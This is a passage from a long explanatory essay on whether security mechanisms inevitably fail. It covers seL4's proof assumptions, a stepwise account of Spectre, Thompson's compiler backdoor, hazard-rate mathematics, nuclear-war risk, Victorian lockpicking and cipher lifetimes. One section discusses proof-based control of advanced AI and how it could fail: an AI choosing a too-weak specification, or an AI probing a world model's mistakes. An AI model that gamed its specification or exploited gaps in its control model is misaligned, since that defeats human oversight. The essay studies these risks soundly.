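According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume, among other things, that about 340 lines of assembly code (for the ARM version) are correct, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code work correctly, and that the hardware behaves as the model predicts. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers acknowledge that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

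### How Spectre leaked secrets through timing

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on a feature of most modern processors. When a processor would have to wait for the result of a check, it predicts the result and continues executing instructions.

1. The attacker finds a program that checks whether a requested position is inside a list before reading from it.
2. The attacker makes many valid requests, which train the processor to guess that the position will be inside the list. Then the attacker requests a position outside it, where a secret byte is stored.
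3. Running ahead, the processor reads the secret byte and uses its value to choose which of 256 places in memory to read next. It copies the contents of that place into the cache, a small, fast memory.
4. The processor discovers that it guessed wrong and discards its results, but it leaves the cache as it is.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. One is faster than the rest because it is already in the cache, and its number is the secret byte.

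The hardware model used in the seL4 proofs doesn't include the contents of the cache or the passage of time, so it doesn't capture the Spectre leak. Böhme describes Spectre as violating seL4's confidentiality guarantee. The developers say the proof remains valid but covers only the channels in the model. Both descriptions are accurate, but the proof doesn't protect a user whose password leaks through a channel outside the model.

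Böhme also cites seL4 as a system that lacked a security property nobody knew was needed until an attacker exploited its absence. That seems slightly unfair, because security researchers had treated timing channels as a separate category for decades, and the seL4 proofs explicitly excluded them. The surprise in 2018 was how much information an attacker could extract through them.

The omission has been hard to repair. *Time Protection* (2018) proposed that operating systems prevent timing leaks as routinely as they prevent programs from reading each other's memory. *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026) explains how seL4 can do this. The kernel gives each group of programs its own part of the larger cache. Before switching between groups, it overwrites the smaller memories inside the processor core with fixed contents, then waits until a set time so that the length of the clean-up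 doesn't leak information.

Researchers have tested these mechanisms on several types of processor, but proving that they work is harder. The original plan was to make the model record every memory address that the kernel touches. Many existing proofs relied on steps that changed nothing in the model, but the new record changes more than 125 times. Sison reported in September 2026 that this had caused more than 685 breakages in them, on top of those the team had already fixed. The project page, Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, describes the full proof as work in progress.

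### Nine ways for a security argument to fail

Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, uses cases like these to argue that we must assume any sufficiently large software system contains exploitable flaws. He gives nine reasons in three groups.

The first group concerns the properties that a secure system needs.

- **Unknown unknowns.** Designers may not realise that a property matters. In 2018 Google gave Android users a tool for cropping images, but the cropped part stayed in the file. Someone who had cropped a card number out of a photo could still have shared it. Researchers reported the flaw in 2023.
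- **Operationalisation.** Designers have to turn a general aim into something that a computer can check. To stop attackers from running their own code, a designer might block a list of dangerous requests to the operating system, but the list may be incomplete, and attackers have other ways to run code.

The second group concerns reasoning about whether a system has those properties.

- **Assumptions.** Bognar and colleagues examined two designs for small processors that protect a sensitive program from other software on the same device. Both had security proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions behind them, such as that every component uses the same key size, and Böhme reports that they found a successful attack through each one.
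- **Abstraction.** A proof about a program can't rule out faults in the machine that runs it. Böhme (2025), in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, gives the example of a bug in some AMD processors, known as Zenbleed, that leaked data between programs and even between virtual machines.
- **Claims that aren't universal.** Testing covers only some of the ways in which a program can run. Years of automated testing of Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions, missed a division by zero that a person found by reading the code.
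- **Fundamental limits.** These are the undecidability results. For instance, no algorithm can tell for every program whether two of its variables ever point to the same place in memory.

The third group concerns people and organisations.

- **The regress of trust.** Every system depends on tools and components that could themselves be compromised, as Ken Thompson showed with a compiler (described below).
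- **Competing points of view.** Microsoft's browser security team found that turning off one feature that speeds up web pages could block half of the attacks seen against Chrome. But users also want fast browsers.
- **Incentives.** A system may look secure only because nobody has a reason to attack it. For several years hackers broke each new iPhone's restrictions within weeks of its release, partly because many people wanted to install forbidden software.

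Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described his attack in his Turing Award lecture. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code. Compilers are programs too, and programmers usually build a new version with an older one. Suppose an attacker adds two instructions to a compiler's source code. One inserts a secret master password whenever the compiler translates the login program. The other inserts both instructions whenever the compiler translates a compiler. The attacker builds this version once, then deletes the additions from the source code. Anyone who uses that compiler to build a new one from the clean source code will get another compromised compiler. Reading the source code of the login program or the compiler won't reveal the attack.

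David Wheeler, a computer scientist, later showed that people can detect such a compiler with a second, independently written one. They compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, use the result to compile the same source code again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit. The seL4 project avoids trusting its compiler in a different way. On some processors, automatic tools prove that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so a compiler that inserted a secret password would fail the check. Both methods still require trust in something, such as the second compiler or the proof-checking tools. But a small proof checker is much easier to inspect than a whole compiler, so the regress matters less than it might seem.

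Böhme's nine challenges are a good guide to what can go wrong, but they don't establish that every large system contains an exploitable flaw. His evidence is a list of examples, most of which show one kind of argument failing in one system. When he says we must assume flaws exist, he is giving advice about how to plan (he recommends using each successful attack to improve the tools that missed it). He goes further when he writes that "for every net, there will always be a fish that slips through," where the nets are security tools and the fish are flaws. His examples show gaps in some tools, so they can't prove that every tool has one.

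### What proofs prevent

Böhme also describes seL4 and CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, as among the most secure systems ever to exist. He writes that a finished proof excludes large classes of flaws. These can be the classes that attackers use most. For example, the C language sets no rule for what happens when a program writes past the end of a list, and attackers can often use such errors to take control. *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* reports that errors for which the language sets no rule cause 72% of the attacks Google has recorded against previously unknown flaws, and 70% of serious vulnerabilities in Chrome. seL4 has a proof that its code follows its specification, and this proof rules out these errors in the kernel's C code.

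The best measured comparison comes from compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues compiled randomly generated programs with several compilers and checked whether the results behaved differently. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced incorrect code without warning, including CompCert, which is partly proved correct. However, CompCert's errors came from parts that the proof didn't cover. After about six years of processor time testing CompCert, the researchers had found none of the errors in its proved optimisation stages that they had found in the other compilers. By early 2011, its latest version was the only compiler they tested in which they could find no incorrect translations.

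Random testing can't rule out remaining errors, and Böhme cites later work by Kang and colleagues, who found a false assumption in CompCert's proof that could lead to a wrong result. But the same tests found plenty of errors in similar compilers without proofs, so the comparison is strong evidence that proofs work where they apply.

Proofs have remained rare mainly because they take so much labour, which AI could reduce. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met those specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a largely automatic proof checker, but on only 27% in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the proof. On the simpler task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96%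 in about a year. Newer models probably do better, but most of these programs were far smaller than an operating system.

People don't have to trust an AI that writes a proof, because a separate checker can reject any step that doesn't follow. AI-written proofs could make it practical to prove many more programs correct, and to repair proofs when a program or model changes, as with the 685 breakages in seL4. But an AI that also writes the specification could make the proof easier by choosing a specification that is too weak. A checker would accept a proof that a cropping tool displays the right part of a picture, even if the tool left the rest in the file. People would still have to decide what to prove and whether the assumptions fit the real machine.

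### Could proofs make advanced AI safe?

Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that this is the only way to guarantee that people can control AI systems more capable than themselves. They proposed software and hardware that would refuse to act without a proof that the action meets human requirements. For example, a machine that makes DNA to order might require proof that a request meets its safety rules. People wouldn't need to understand the AI that produced the proof, because they could check the proof with a simple program. Tegmark and Omohundro stressed that even the most intelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible.

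Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) developed a more general framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof could show that the probability of harm is below some limit instead of ruling out harm completely.

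Critics doubt that anyone could write the first two parts for an AI that acts freely in the world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about physical events would need models and measurements far more complete than any we have. The seL4 proofs had to assume that one processor behaved as expected, but it didn't. A proof that an AI won't cause a pandemic would need assumptions about biology, laboratories and the people who work in them.

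"Harm" is also hard to define. A specification that forbids any action that might contribute to a death would stop an AI from designing a car, while a looser one might permit something terrible that nobody had thought of. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, but the proof applies to a model, and the real system may allow things that are impossible in the model. For example, Spectre was impossible in seL4's model but works on real processors.

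Proponents reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can be cautious, allowing for everything the real system might do and more. If engineers know only that a bridge's limit is between 10 and 14 tonnes, they can prove a robot's load is safe by assuming the limit is 10. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, safer system when they disagree. Proponents also suggest starting with limited tasks, such as controlling a power grid, for which engineers already have good models.

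This answer is convincing for limited tasks, but less so for an AI that can do almost anything a person can. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and its designers are 99% sure that it is. The overall chance could still be about 1%, because the proof doesn't limit what happens if the model is wrong. Improving the proof to one in a billion would barely change that figure. The designers would need better reasons to trust the model, which have to come from observation and testing. A cautious model may justify much more than 99% confidence for a bridge, but nobody has yet shown how to justify that much confidence for an AI that could look for the model's mistakes.

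## If a mechanism can fail, must it fail eventually?

A 1% chance of failure every year is worse than a one-time 1% chance that a world model is wrong, because the yearly chances accumulate. This is the best argument that whatever can fail eventually will, but it works only if the yearly chance doesn't shrink too quickly.

### How yearly risks accumulate

The hazard rate, h(t), measures a mechanism's chance of failing in the next short period, given that it has survived until time t. With a hazard rate of 0.01 per year, for example, the chance of failing in the next day is about 1 in 36,500. Adding up the hazard from the start until time t gives the accumulated hazard, H(t), and the probability of surviving that long is

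S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

The exponential appears because a mechanism must survive every short period within a long one. The chances of surviving each short period multiply, which adds the hazards in the exponent.

If the accumulated hazard H(t) grows without limit, S(t) falls towards zero and failure is certain in the long run. If H(t) levels off, the mechanism has some chance of never failing. For instance, if H(t) never exceeds 0.1, that chance is at least 90%.

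It is often easier to work in whole years. Let pₖ be the chance that a mechanism fails in year k if it has survived until then. The chance of surviving n years is

S(n) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

As long as a mechanism's chance of failure is below 100% in every year, it is certain to fail eventually if and only if those yearly chances add up to infinity.

If a mechanism has a constant 1% chance of failing each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so its chance of failing within that century is about 63%. The probability that it never fails is zero.

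In the second, the chance of failure is 1/k in year k, starting in year 2. It is a half in year 2, a third in year 3 and 1% by year 100. The chance of surviving to the end of year n is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/n. This falls towards zero as n grows, so failure is certain even though the yearly chance of failure also falls towards zero.

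In the third case, the chance of failure in year k is 1/k², again starting from year 2. The chance of surviving through year n is then 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … × (1 − 1/n²) = (n + 1)/(2n). This falls toward a half but never below it, so the mechanism has a one-half chance of never failing.

| Chance of failing in year k | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
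| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1/k | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/k² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

The third mechanism could fail in any year from the second onwards, yet it may well never fail. So a mechanism that can fail won't necessarily do so eventually, even if nobody ever retires it. The longer a mechanism of this kind survives, the more likely it is never to fail, and one that has survived 99 years has a 99% chance of never failing.

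### Which mechanisms have which hazard

A constant hazard is a reasonable assumption when nothing important changes and nobody learns. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody in an office loses the master key. If new staff are as careless as the people they replace, a long run without a loss doesn't make the next year any safer.

The second example fits a lock of unknown strength. Suppose a lock can withstand the strongest attack that burglars made in its first year, but nothing stronger, and that burglars get neither better nor worse. The lock survives n years only if the strongest attack in those years came in the first, which has a probability of 1/n. The hazard falls even though the lock and the burglars stay the same, because each year without a burglary is evidence that the lock is stronger than most. The lock still fails eventually, since a stronger attack than any so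 far is always possible.

A hazard that falls as fast as 1/k² needs something more, such as attackers who lose interest. A thief who steals an encrypted laptop containing a company's sales plans has a good reason to attack the encryption this month, less reason next year and hardly any after a decade. Owners could achieve the same effect by repairing flaws quickly enough, though whether software makers do so depends on how fast they add new ones. A mechanism may also be sound. If there is a 50% chance that a cipher has no usable flaw, its chance of ever failing is at most 50%.

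Hazards can also rise over time, as they do for a safe built in 1950 that faces better drills every decade. If thieves stay interested and the owner never replaces it, somebody will almost certainly open it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's theorem is most plausible for mechanisms like this one, which stay the same while attackers improve. But whether it holds in such cases depends on how persistent the attackers are and how long the owner keeps the safe, as well as on the safe's imperfections.

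### Repeated attempts

The same reasoning applies to attempts instead of years. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A burglar who types random four-digit codes into a keypad has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in on each attempt, and a 63% chance of getting in within 10,000 attempts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same, but real attempts often don't meet these conditions. A burglar who never tries the same four-digit code twice is certain to succeed within 10,000 attempts. Dependence can also help the defender. Suppose a bent wire always works on 1% of the locks in a city and never on the rest. A burglar who tries it a thousand times on one door still has only a 1% chance of success, but the formula with p = 0.01 would give more than 99.99%. The formula would apply if the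 burglar tried the wire on a thousand doors with locks chosen at random.

Defenders can also limit n. A cash machine that keeps a card after three wrong codes gives a thief who guesses at random a 3 in 10,000 chance, and the thief can't improve it by waiting.

### Is nuclear war inevitable?

People have had the same argument about nuclear war. In 1985, Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, claimed to have proved that a third world war was a mathematical certainty unless nations changed course. His *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* treats global war as a state the world can enter but never leave, and compares relying on nuclear deterrence to playing Russian roulette. Hellman counted every small war, every threat of violence and every day on which a missile or computer could fail as another pull of the trigger. With one bullet in six chambers and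 the cylinder spun before each pull, the chance of being shot is about 17% on the first pull, 67% within six pulls and 97% within 20.

Hellman thought that reducing the risk of nuclear war wouldn't help in the long run. In *Nuclear War*, a later book chapter, he imagined Russian roulette with a 600-chamber revolver. A player could expect to live 100 times as long as with a six-chamber one, but would still be shot eventually.

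This is correct if the risk is constant, or if it always stays above some fixed positive level. But in 1985 Hellman made the stronger claim that war was inevitable even if the probability varied with time, "so long as it stays bigger than zero". The 1/k² example shows that this is false, since its yearly chance varies but always stays above zero.

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) found in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that if the yearly risk of nuclear war falls by the same proportion every year, the probability that war ever happens stays below one, whatever the starting risk. Suppose the risk begins at 1% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. The yearly chances then add up to 0.2, and the chance that war ever happens is about 18%. If the risk falls by only 1% each year, the yearly chances add up to 1 and the chance of war is 63%, the same as in a century of constant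 1% risk.

Avenhaus and colleagues also found that war eventually becomes certain if the yearly reductions in risk themselves shrink at a constant rate. For example, if nations cut the risk by 10% in the first year, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, it never falls below about 81% of its starting level. A yearly risk of 1% would settle at about 0.8%, and the overall chance of war would keep rising towards 100%.

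Even a constant yearly risk of war doesn't make war certain if the world can permanently end that risk. Hellman's own model includes this possibility, a "world beyond war" that nations would never leave. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of war and a 3% chance of reaching this permanent peace. One of them will eventually happen, and the chance that war comes first is 1 in 4. Similarly, a security mechanism with a constant risk of failure may be retired before it fails.

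Hellman later defended the constant rate on practical grounds in a chapter called *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. He accepted that the danger had varied greatly, and thought the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence. But because nobody knows when the next such month will come, he used a constant rate for the future and estimated it at around 1% a year.

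That is reasonable for the next few decades, but it doesn't support a conclusion about the infinite future, because not knowing when crises will come is different from knowing that they will keep coming equally often. The historical record can't settle this either. If the risk had been a constant 7% a year, the chance of getting through the 70 years after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 would have been less than 1%, so the record is good evidence against a rate that high. But with a constant 1% risk, the chance would have been about even, and a falling risk could easily have allowed survival over the same period.

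The disagreement matters much less over a human lifetime. With a constant 1% annual risk, a child born today has about a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war within 85 years. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by 1% of its value each year, the chance is about 44%. Hellman's main purpose was to reduce the danger, and either figure is a very good reason to do so, even if war is not inevitable.

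### Can anyone refute "just wait longer"?

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker reply to apparent counterexamples by predicting that they will fail eventually, but they set no deadline. If a lock has survived for 50 years, they can say that it will fail in the next 50, and after a century they can say the same again. A failure would confirm the prediction for that lock, but no period of survival could refute it. If the owner scraps the lock before it fails, nobody can test whether it would have failed later.

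A claim can be irrefutable in this way and still be true. No living person, however old, is a counterexample to the claim that everyone eventually dies. We believe it because death rates rise steeply in old age and we know a lot about the biological causes of ageing. A similar case for security mechanisms would need evidence that their hazard rates stay high, which the list of failures from 2016 doesn't provide.

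Even good data couldn't show whether a mechanism must eventually fail. Two locks could have the same hazard for a thousand years, after which one lock's hazard stays constant and the other's falls like 1/k². The first lock will certainly fail and the second may never fail, but a thousand years of records couldn't distinguish them. Anyone who claims that failure is certain therefore needs a reason to expect the hazard to persist, such as attackers who keep improving.

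A prediction with a deadline can be tested. Around 1960, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years at most if there was no agreement on tests, the arms race accelerated and more countries joined in. His conditions were never fully met, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to ban all but underground tests. If the conditions had been met, ten years without an explosion would have shown that he was wrong.

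The difficulty of refuting claims like these affects which defences people use. In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research pointed out that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure. He argued that nobody can therefore refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. Suppose a company insists that staff must change their passwords every month. To refute this, a critic would need to find a secure company without the rule. If the critic finds one that has gone ten years without a breach, the rule's defenders can answer that it hasn't had a breach yet and that the critic just needs to wait longer.

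Herley thinks this makes security measures accumulate. He writes that "once we go wrong we stay wrong", because new or even imagined attacks give people reasons to add measures, but no observation ever gives them a reason to remove one.

The security expert Bruce Schneier thought this was mostly true. In a blog post also called *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Schneier (2016) gave the example of airports, where it is easier to demand that everyone take off their shoes than to show that they needn't. But he added that people can still choose between measures by estimating how much they cost and how well they work. Herley agreed in the comments, and also accepted that people can prove that a system has a specific property or lacks a specific flaw. He objected to using an argument about a sufficiently motivated attacker to justify a measure with no measurable benefit.

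A mechanism's survival is still evidence that its hazard is low, even though it isn't proof that the mechanism will never fail. If a mechanism with a constant hazard survives 100 years, we can be fairly confident that the hazard is below 3% a year, because at 3% it would last that long only about 5% of the time. Showing that the hazard is below 1 in 100,000 a year would take about 300,000 years of observation, or 30,000 similar mechanisms observed for ten years each. Survival records can therefore show that a mechanism is good enough for a garden shed, but they are much less useful when even a tiny yearly risk would be too high.

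### Does every security claim have a lifetime?

In *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015), Dusko Pavlovic, a computer scientist at the University of Hawaii, argued that "every security claim has a lifetime" and eventually needs improvement. He based this on a comparison with science. The physicist Richard Feynman said that experiments can prove a theory wrong but never prove it right, because a later experiment may contradict it. Pavlovic argued that, similarly, a system may have passed every test so far, but someone may later devise a new attack or a better model and find that the system was insecure all along.

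This is a good argument for uncertainty, but it doesn't show that every claim will fail. A theory that experiments can't prove may still never be disproved. William Harvey argued in 1628 that blood circulates around the body. No finite number of observations could prove this of every human being, but nobody has had to abandon it. Some security claims may last just as well. Pavlovic's argument also leaves out attackers, their resources and how often they try, so it can't establish a hazard rate.

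A claim about a mechanism can also become false without the mechanism failing. A locksmith may truthfully say that no known tool opens a certain type of lock. If somebody invents such a tool next year, the claim will no longer be true, but burglars may never use the tool on a particular lock of that type.

Pavlovic supports his thesis by noting that cryptographers have long known every key has a lifetime. But people often set that lifetime themselves. They replace a key on a fixed date because the risk that someone will steal it or work it out increases with use, so a key may reach the end of its lifetime without ever having failed.

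The rest of his paper treats trust as a hypothesis to test with statistics, which fits the evidence better than a fixed lifetime does. In one toy example, a trustworthy system behaves acceptably 98% of the time and causes delays 1% of the time, while an untrustworthy one behaves acceptably 9.8% of the time and causes delays 90% of the time. If both are equally likely at first, one acceptable action raises the probability that the system is trustworthy to about 91%, and a second raises it to 99%. A single delay at the start would lower it to about 1%. Trust can therefore grow with experience, though it never reaches certainty. However, these figures assume that an untrustworthy system doesn't hide what it is, so tests like this would miss a spy who behaves perfectly until the right moment.

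### What a finite service life changes

If an owner needs a mechanism for only T years, what matters to her is its chance of failing within those years:

1 − S(T) = 1 − exp(−H(T))

The chance of failure over a fixed period can be small even if failure is certain in the long run. A lock with a constant 1% chance of failing each year has only about a 5% chance of failing within five years. To keep the chance of failure below 1% over 30 years, the owner needs a lock whose chance of failing each year is no more than about 1 in 3,000. She can use that limit to choose a lock, which she couldn't do if she knew only that the lock would eventually fail.

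A security mechanism may remain open to attack after its user stops using it. An eavesdropper who keeps a copy of an encrypted medical record can still attack it years after the hospital switches to a new cipher.

A small yearly risk can become serious over a long period. Hellman, in *Rethinking National Security*, calculated that a 1 in 500 yearly risk of a third world war would add up to nearly 1 in 6 (more precisely, about 15%) over a newborn's 80-year life expectancy. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI system whose failure nobody could undo.

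Replacing mechanisms doesn't necessarily help if the need for protection never ends. Suppose a bank fits a new lock every five years, and each lock has a 5% chance of failing while in service. Over a century the bank uses 20 locks, and the chance that at least one fails is about 64%, almost the same as for a single lock with a constant 1% chance of failing each year. But if each new lock is half as likely to fail as the one before, the chance that any of them ever fails stays below 10%, even if the bank keeps replacing its locks forever.

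## How long have locks and ciphers withstood attack?

Whether a security mechanism is certain to fail eventually depends on how its risk of failure changes over time, and the best evidence about that risk is how long real mechanisms have lasted. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker claim that every security technology in history has eventually failed, but the one-time pad is an exception, at least for secrecy. Victorian locks are a good test of the claim because their makers invited people to attack them.

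### The locks that nobody could pick

By 1851, the names of two London lock-makers, Chubb and Bramah, had come to stand for "perfect security", according to Slate's *A History of Lockpicking From 99 Percent Invisible and Roman Mars* (2015). Chubb's "detector" lock, patented in 1818, jammed if anyone tampered with it, which warned the owner. Bramah kept a padlock in its Piccadilly shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it.

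The offer stood for decades, but this is weaker evidence of the Bramah lock's security than it seems, because *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) lists only one attempt on the lock before 1851. A mechanic failed to open it in a week-long trial in 1817.

Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 to represent the New York firm Day & Newell. On 22 July, in front of eleven witnesses, he opened a Chubb lock on a strongroom door in Westminster within 25 minutes, then locked it again in seven minutes without damaging it. Two days later he started on the Bramah padlock, which three arbitrators had given him 30 days to open. He succeeded after working for 51 hours over 16 days. The original key still worked, and the arbitrators awarded him the 200 guineas.

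The Bramah firm paid but protested that nobody had watched Hobbs work, and that the arbitrators had waited a day before trying the key, which would have given him time to repair any damage. It also objected that he had fixed apparatus to the wood around the lock, which a burglar could hardly do to an iron door without someone noticing. The firm added that the padlock was about forty years old and worse than its current models, though Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021) dates it to 1790, which would make it 61 years old. The Exhibition's jury also doubted that picking a lock under such unusual conditions proved it insecure.

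These objections are reasonable if the question is whether a burglar could have opened the padlock, since few burglars have 51 hours. But the sign in the window had challenged anyone to open it with any instrument, and Hobbs met that challenge. The objections are much weaker for the Chubb lock, because a burglar may well have 25 minutes. Scientific American's *Hobbs and Chubb Again* describes an insurance office that couldn't open its own strongroom. Chubb told the directors they would have to cut the door down, but Hobbs and one of his workmen opened it after ten minutes' work on the lock.

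Thieves, however, seem to have made little use of what Hobbs showed. George Price, a safe-maker, made "numerous enquiries" in the 1850s and found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock. A decade later he examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found that only two involved lock-picking. The thieves who stole gold from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 got past Chubb locks by copying the keys. In 1865 a gang robbed a jeweller in Cornhill by forcing open the body of his safe rather than its lock. Churchill thinks the contests may even have made such burglaries easier, because they led makers to concentrate on locks and neglect safes.

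### What happened in the other contests

Churchill's table of contests from 1817 to 1867 includes 13 attempts to pick a lock. Seven failed, including all five before 1851. Challengers claimed success in the other six, but the maker disputed the result or its fairness in at least five of those.

Some locks that survived one attempt were later picked. The locksmith Garbutt spent 30 days on a Day & Newell lock in the autumn of 1851 and returned it unopened, but Linda Hall Library reports that the American locksmith Linus Yale picked that design soon afterwards. Hobbs failed to open Edwin Cotterill's "climax detector" lock within 24 hours in 1854. In 1859 he claimed to have picked one in private, though Cotterill said it was a poor specimen. Cotterill still insisted in 1862 that it was "rather too late in the history of my locks to dispute their security".

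Hobbs's success caused alarm at first. The Spectator's *Locks Ruined* compared the merchants' dismay to Spain's at losing Gibraltar. Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock* says the Bank of England switched to American locks, but gives no source. Most customers don't seem to have abandoned the English firms. Chubb's sales barely changed at first, then roughly doubled between 1850–51 and 1860–61, helped by a growing economy. Makers brought out improved locks. They also applied for many more patents, partly because an 1852 law encouraged applications. Bramah put an improved padlock in its window with another 200-guinea challenge, then withdrew it. One account from the time says this was because somebody had accepted, while Churchill says too many passers-by were making idle applications.

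### How long ciphers have lasted

The Day & Newell lock at the Exhibition had a key with 15 movable pieces. A thief who tried one arrangement a minute would have needed about 2.5 million years to try them all. That figure was correct, but Yale opened the lock without trying them all. Cryptographers have made the same kind of estimate for ciphers that were later broken without trying every key.

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, gives each user a public key containing the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who can find the two primes can read the user's messages. The inventors offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt a message protected by a 129-digit product, now called RSA-129. They estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years (Rivest, 2026, *On the growth of cryptography*). About 600 volunteers did it in eight months, finishing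 in April 1994, 17 years after the challenge. By then, computers had become faster, and mathematicians had found much better ways to factor large numbers.

In 1874, the economist William Stanley Jevons thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, but Derrick Lehmer found them in 1903.

The table below gives the dates of some well-known ciphers and hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which people use to check that nobody has altered the file. "Broken" means someone publicly demonstrated an attack, even if nobody had used it to cause harm.

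| Mechanism | Introduced | Broken | Years | What the attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, a cipher | 1976 | 1997 | 21 | Thousands of volunteers' computers for several months |
| RSA-129, a single RSA key | 1977 | 1994 | 17 | About 600 volunteers for eight months |
| MD5, a hash function | 1991 | 2004 | 13 | About an hour on a large computer |
| SHA-1, a hash function | 1995 | 2017 | 22 | About 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time |
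| SIKE, a way to agree on keys | 2017 | 2022 | 5 | About an hour on one processor core |
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys | 1977 (the method) | No | 49 so far | |
| Elliptic-curve cryptography | 1985 | No | 41 so far | |
| AES, a cipher | 2001 | No | 25 so far | |
| SHA-256, a hash function | 2002 | No | 24 so far | |

DES, once the American government's standard cipher, had a 56-bit key, so there were about 72 quadrillion keys to try. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could find a key in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. DES failed because its key was too short. Its design held up well, since the best known shortcut required trillions of messages whose contents the attacker already knew.

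The hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 failed because of their designs. A hash function should make it infeasible to find a collision, which is a pair of files with the same fingerprint. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues found collisions for MD5 in 2004, and by 2012 investigators had discovered that the spying program Flame had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate. But nobody has published a practical way to find a file that matches a given MD5 fingerprint.

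Researchers described a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced a collision in 2017, so users had 12 years' warning. SIKE's designers had almost no warning. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in its competition for ciphers that could resist quantum computers. By the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had published an attack that used a theorem from 1997 to recover a key on an ordinary processor.

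The best published attack on AES with a 128-bit key is only about four times faster than trying every key. Even with that shortcut, a billion machines each testing a trillion keys a second would need nearly three billion years. This estimate would be just as wrong as the one for RSA-129 if somebody found a much better method. A better reason to trust AES is that many of the world's best cryptographers have attacked it for over 25 years and made little progress.

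### Will quantum computers break RSA?

In 1994 Peter Shor devised a method that would let a large quantum computer factor numbers quickly. The method would break RSA, and a version of it would break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large and reliable enough to do this.

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break public-key cryptography have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that a machine with 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. In March 2026 researchers at Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a common type of elliptic-curve key in minutes. The largest general-purpose machines in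 2025 had roughly a thousand qubits and made too many errors to run such a long calculation.

Governments have started to set dates for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A November 2024 draft from NIST would discourage the use of 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallow both methods altogether after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to plan their migration by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Google has set a target of 2029.

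Even a replacement that arrives before the first large quantum computer may come too late for messages that eavesdroppers have already copied. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple inequality. If a secret must last x years, migration takes y years and a capable machine is z years away, the secret is in danger whenever

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital needs nine years to migrate to a new cipher and its records must stay private for 30 years. The last records it sends under the old cipher are at risk if a machine that can break that cipher arrives within 39 years. For a password that changes every month, the hospital only has to finish migrating about a month before the machine arrives.

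Quantum computers are a much smaller threat to AES. The best known quantum attack would still need an impractical amount of work, and users can move to a 256-bit key.

### Which failures support the theorem?

These cases involve four kinds of failure, and they don't support the 2016 theorem equally.

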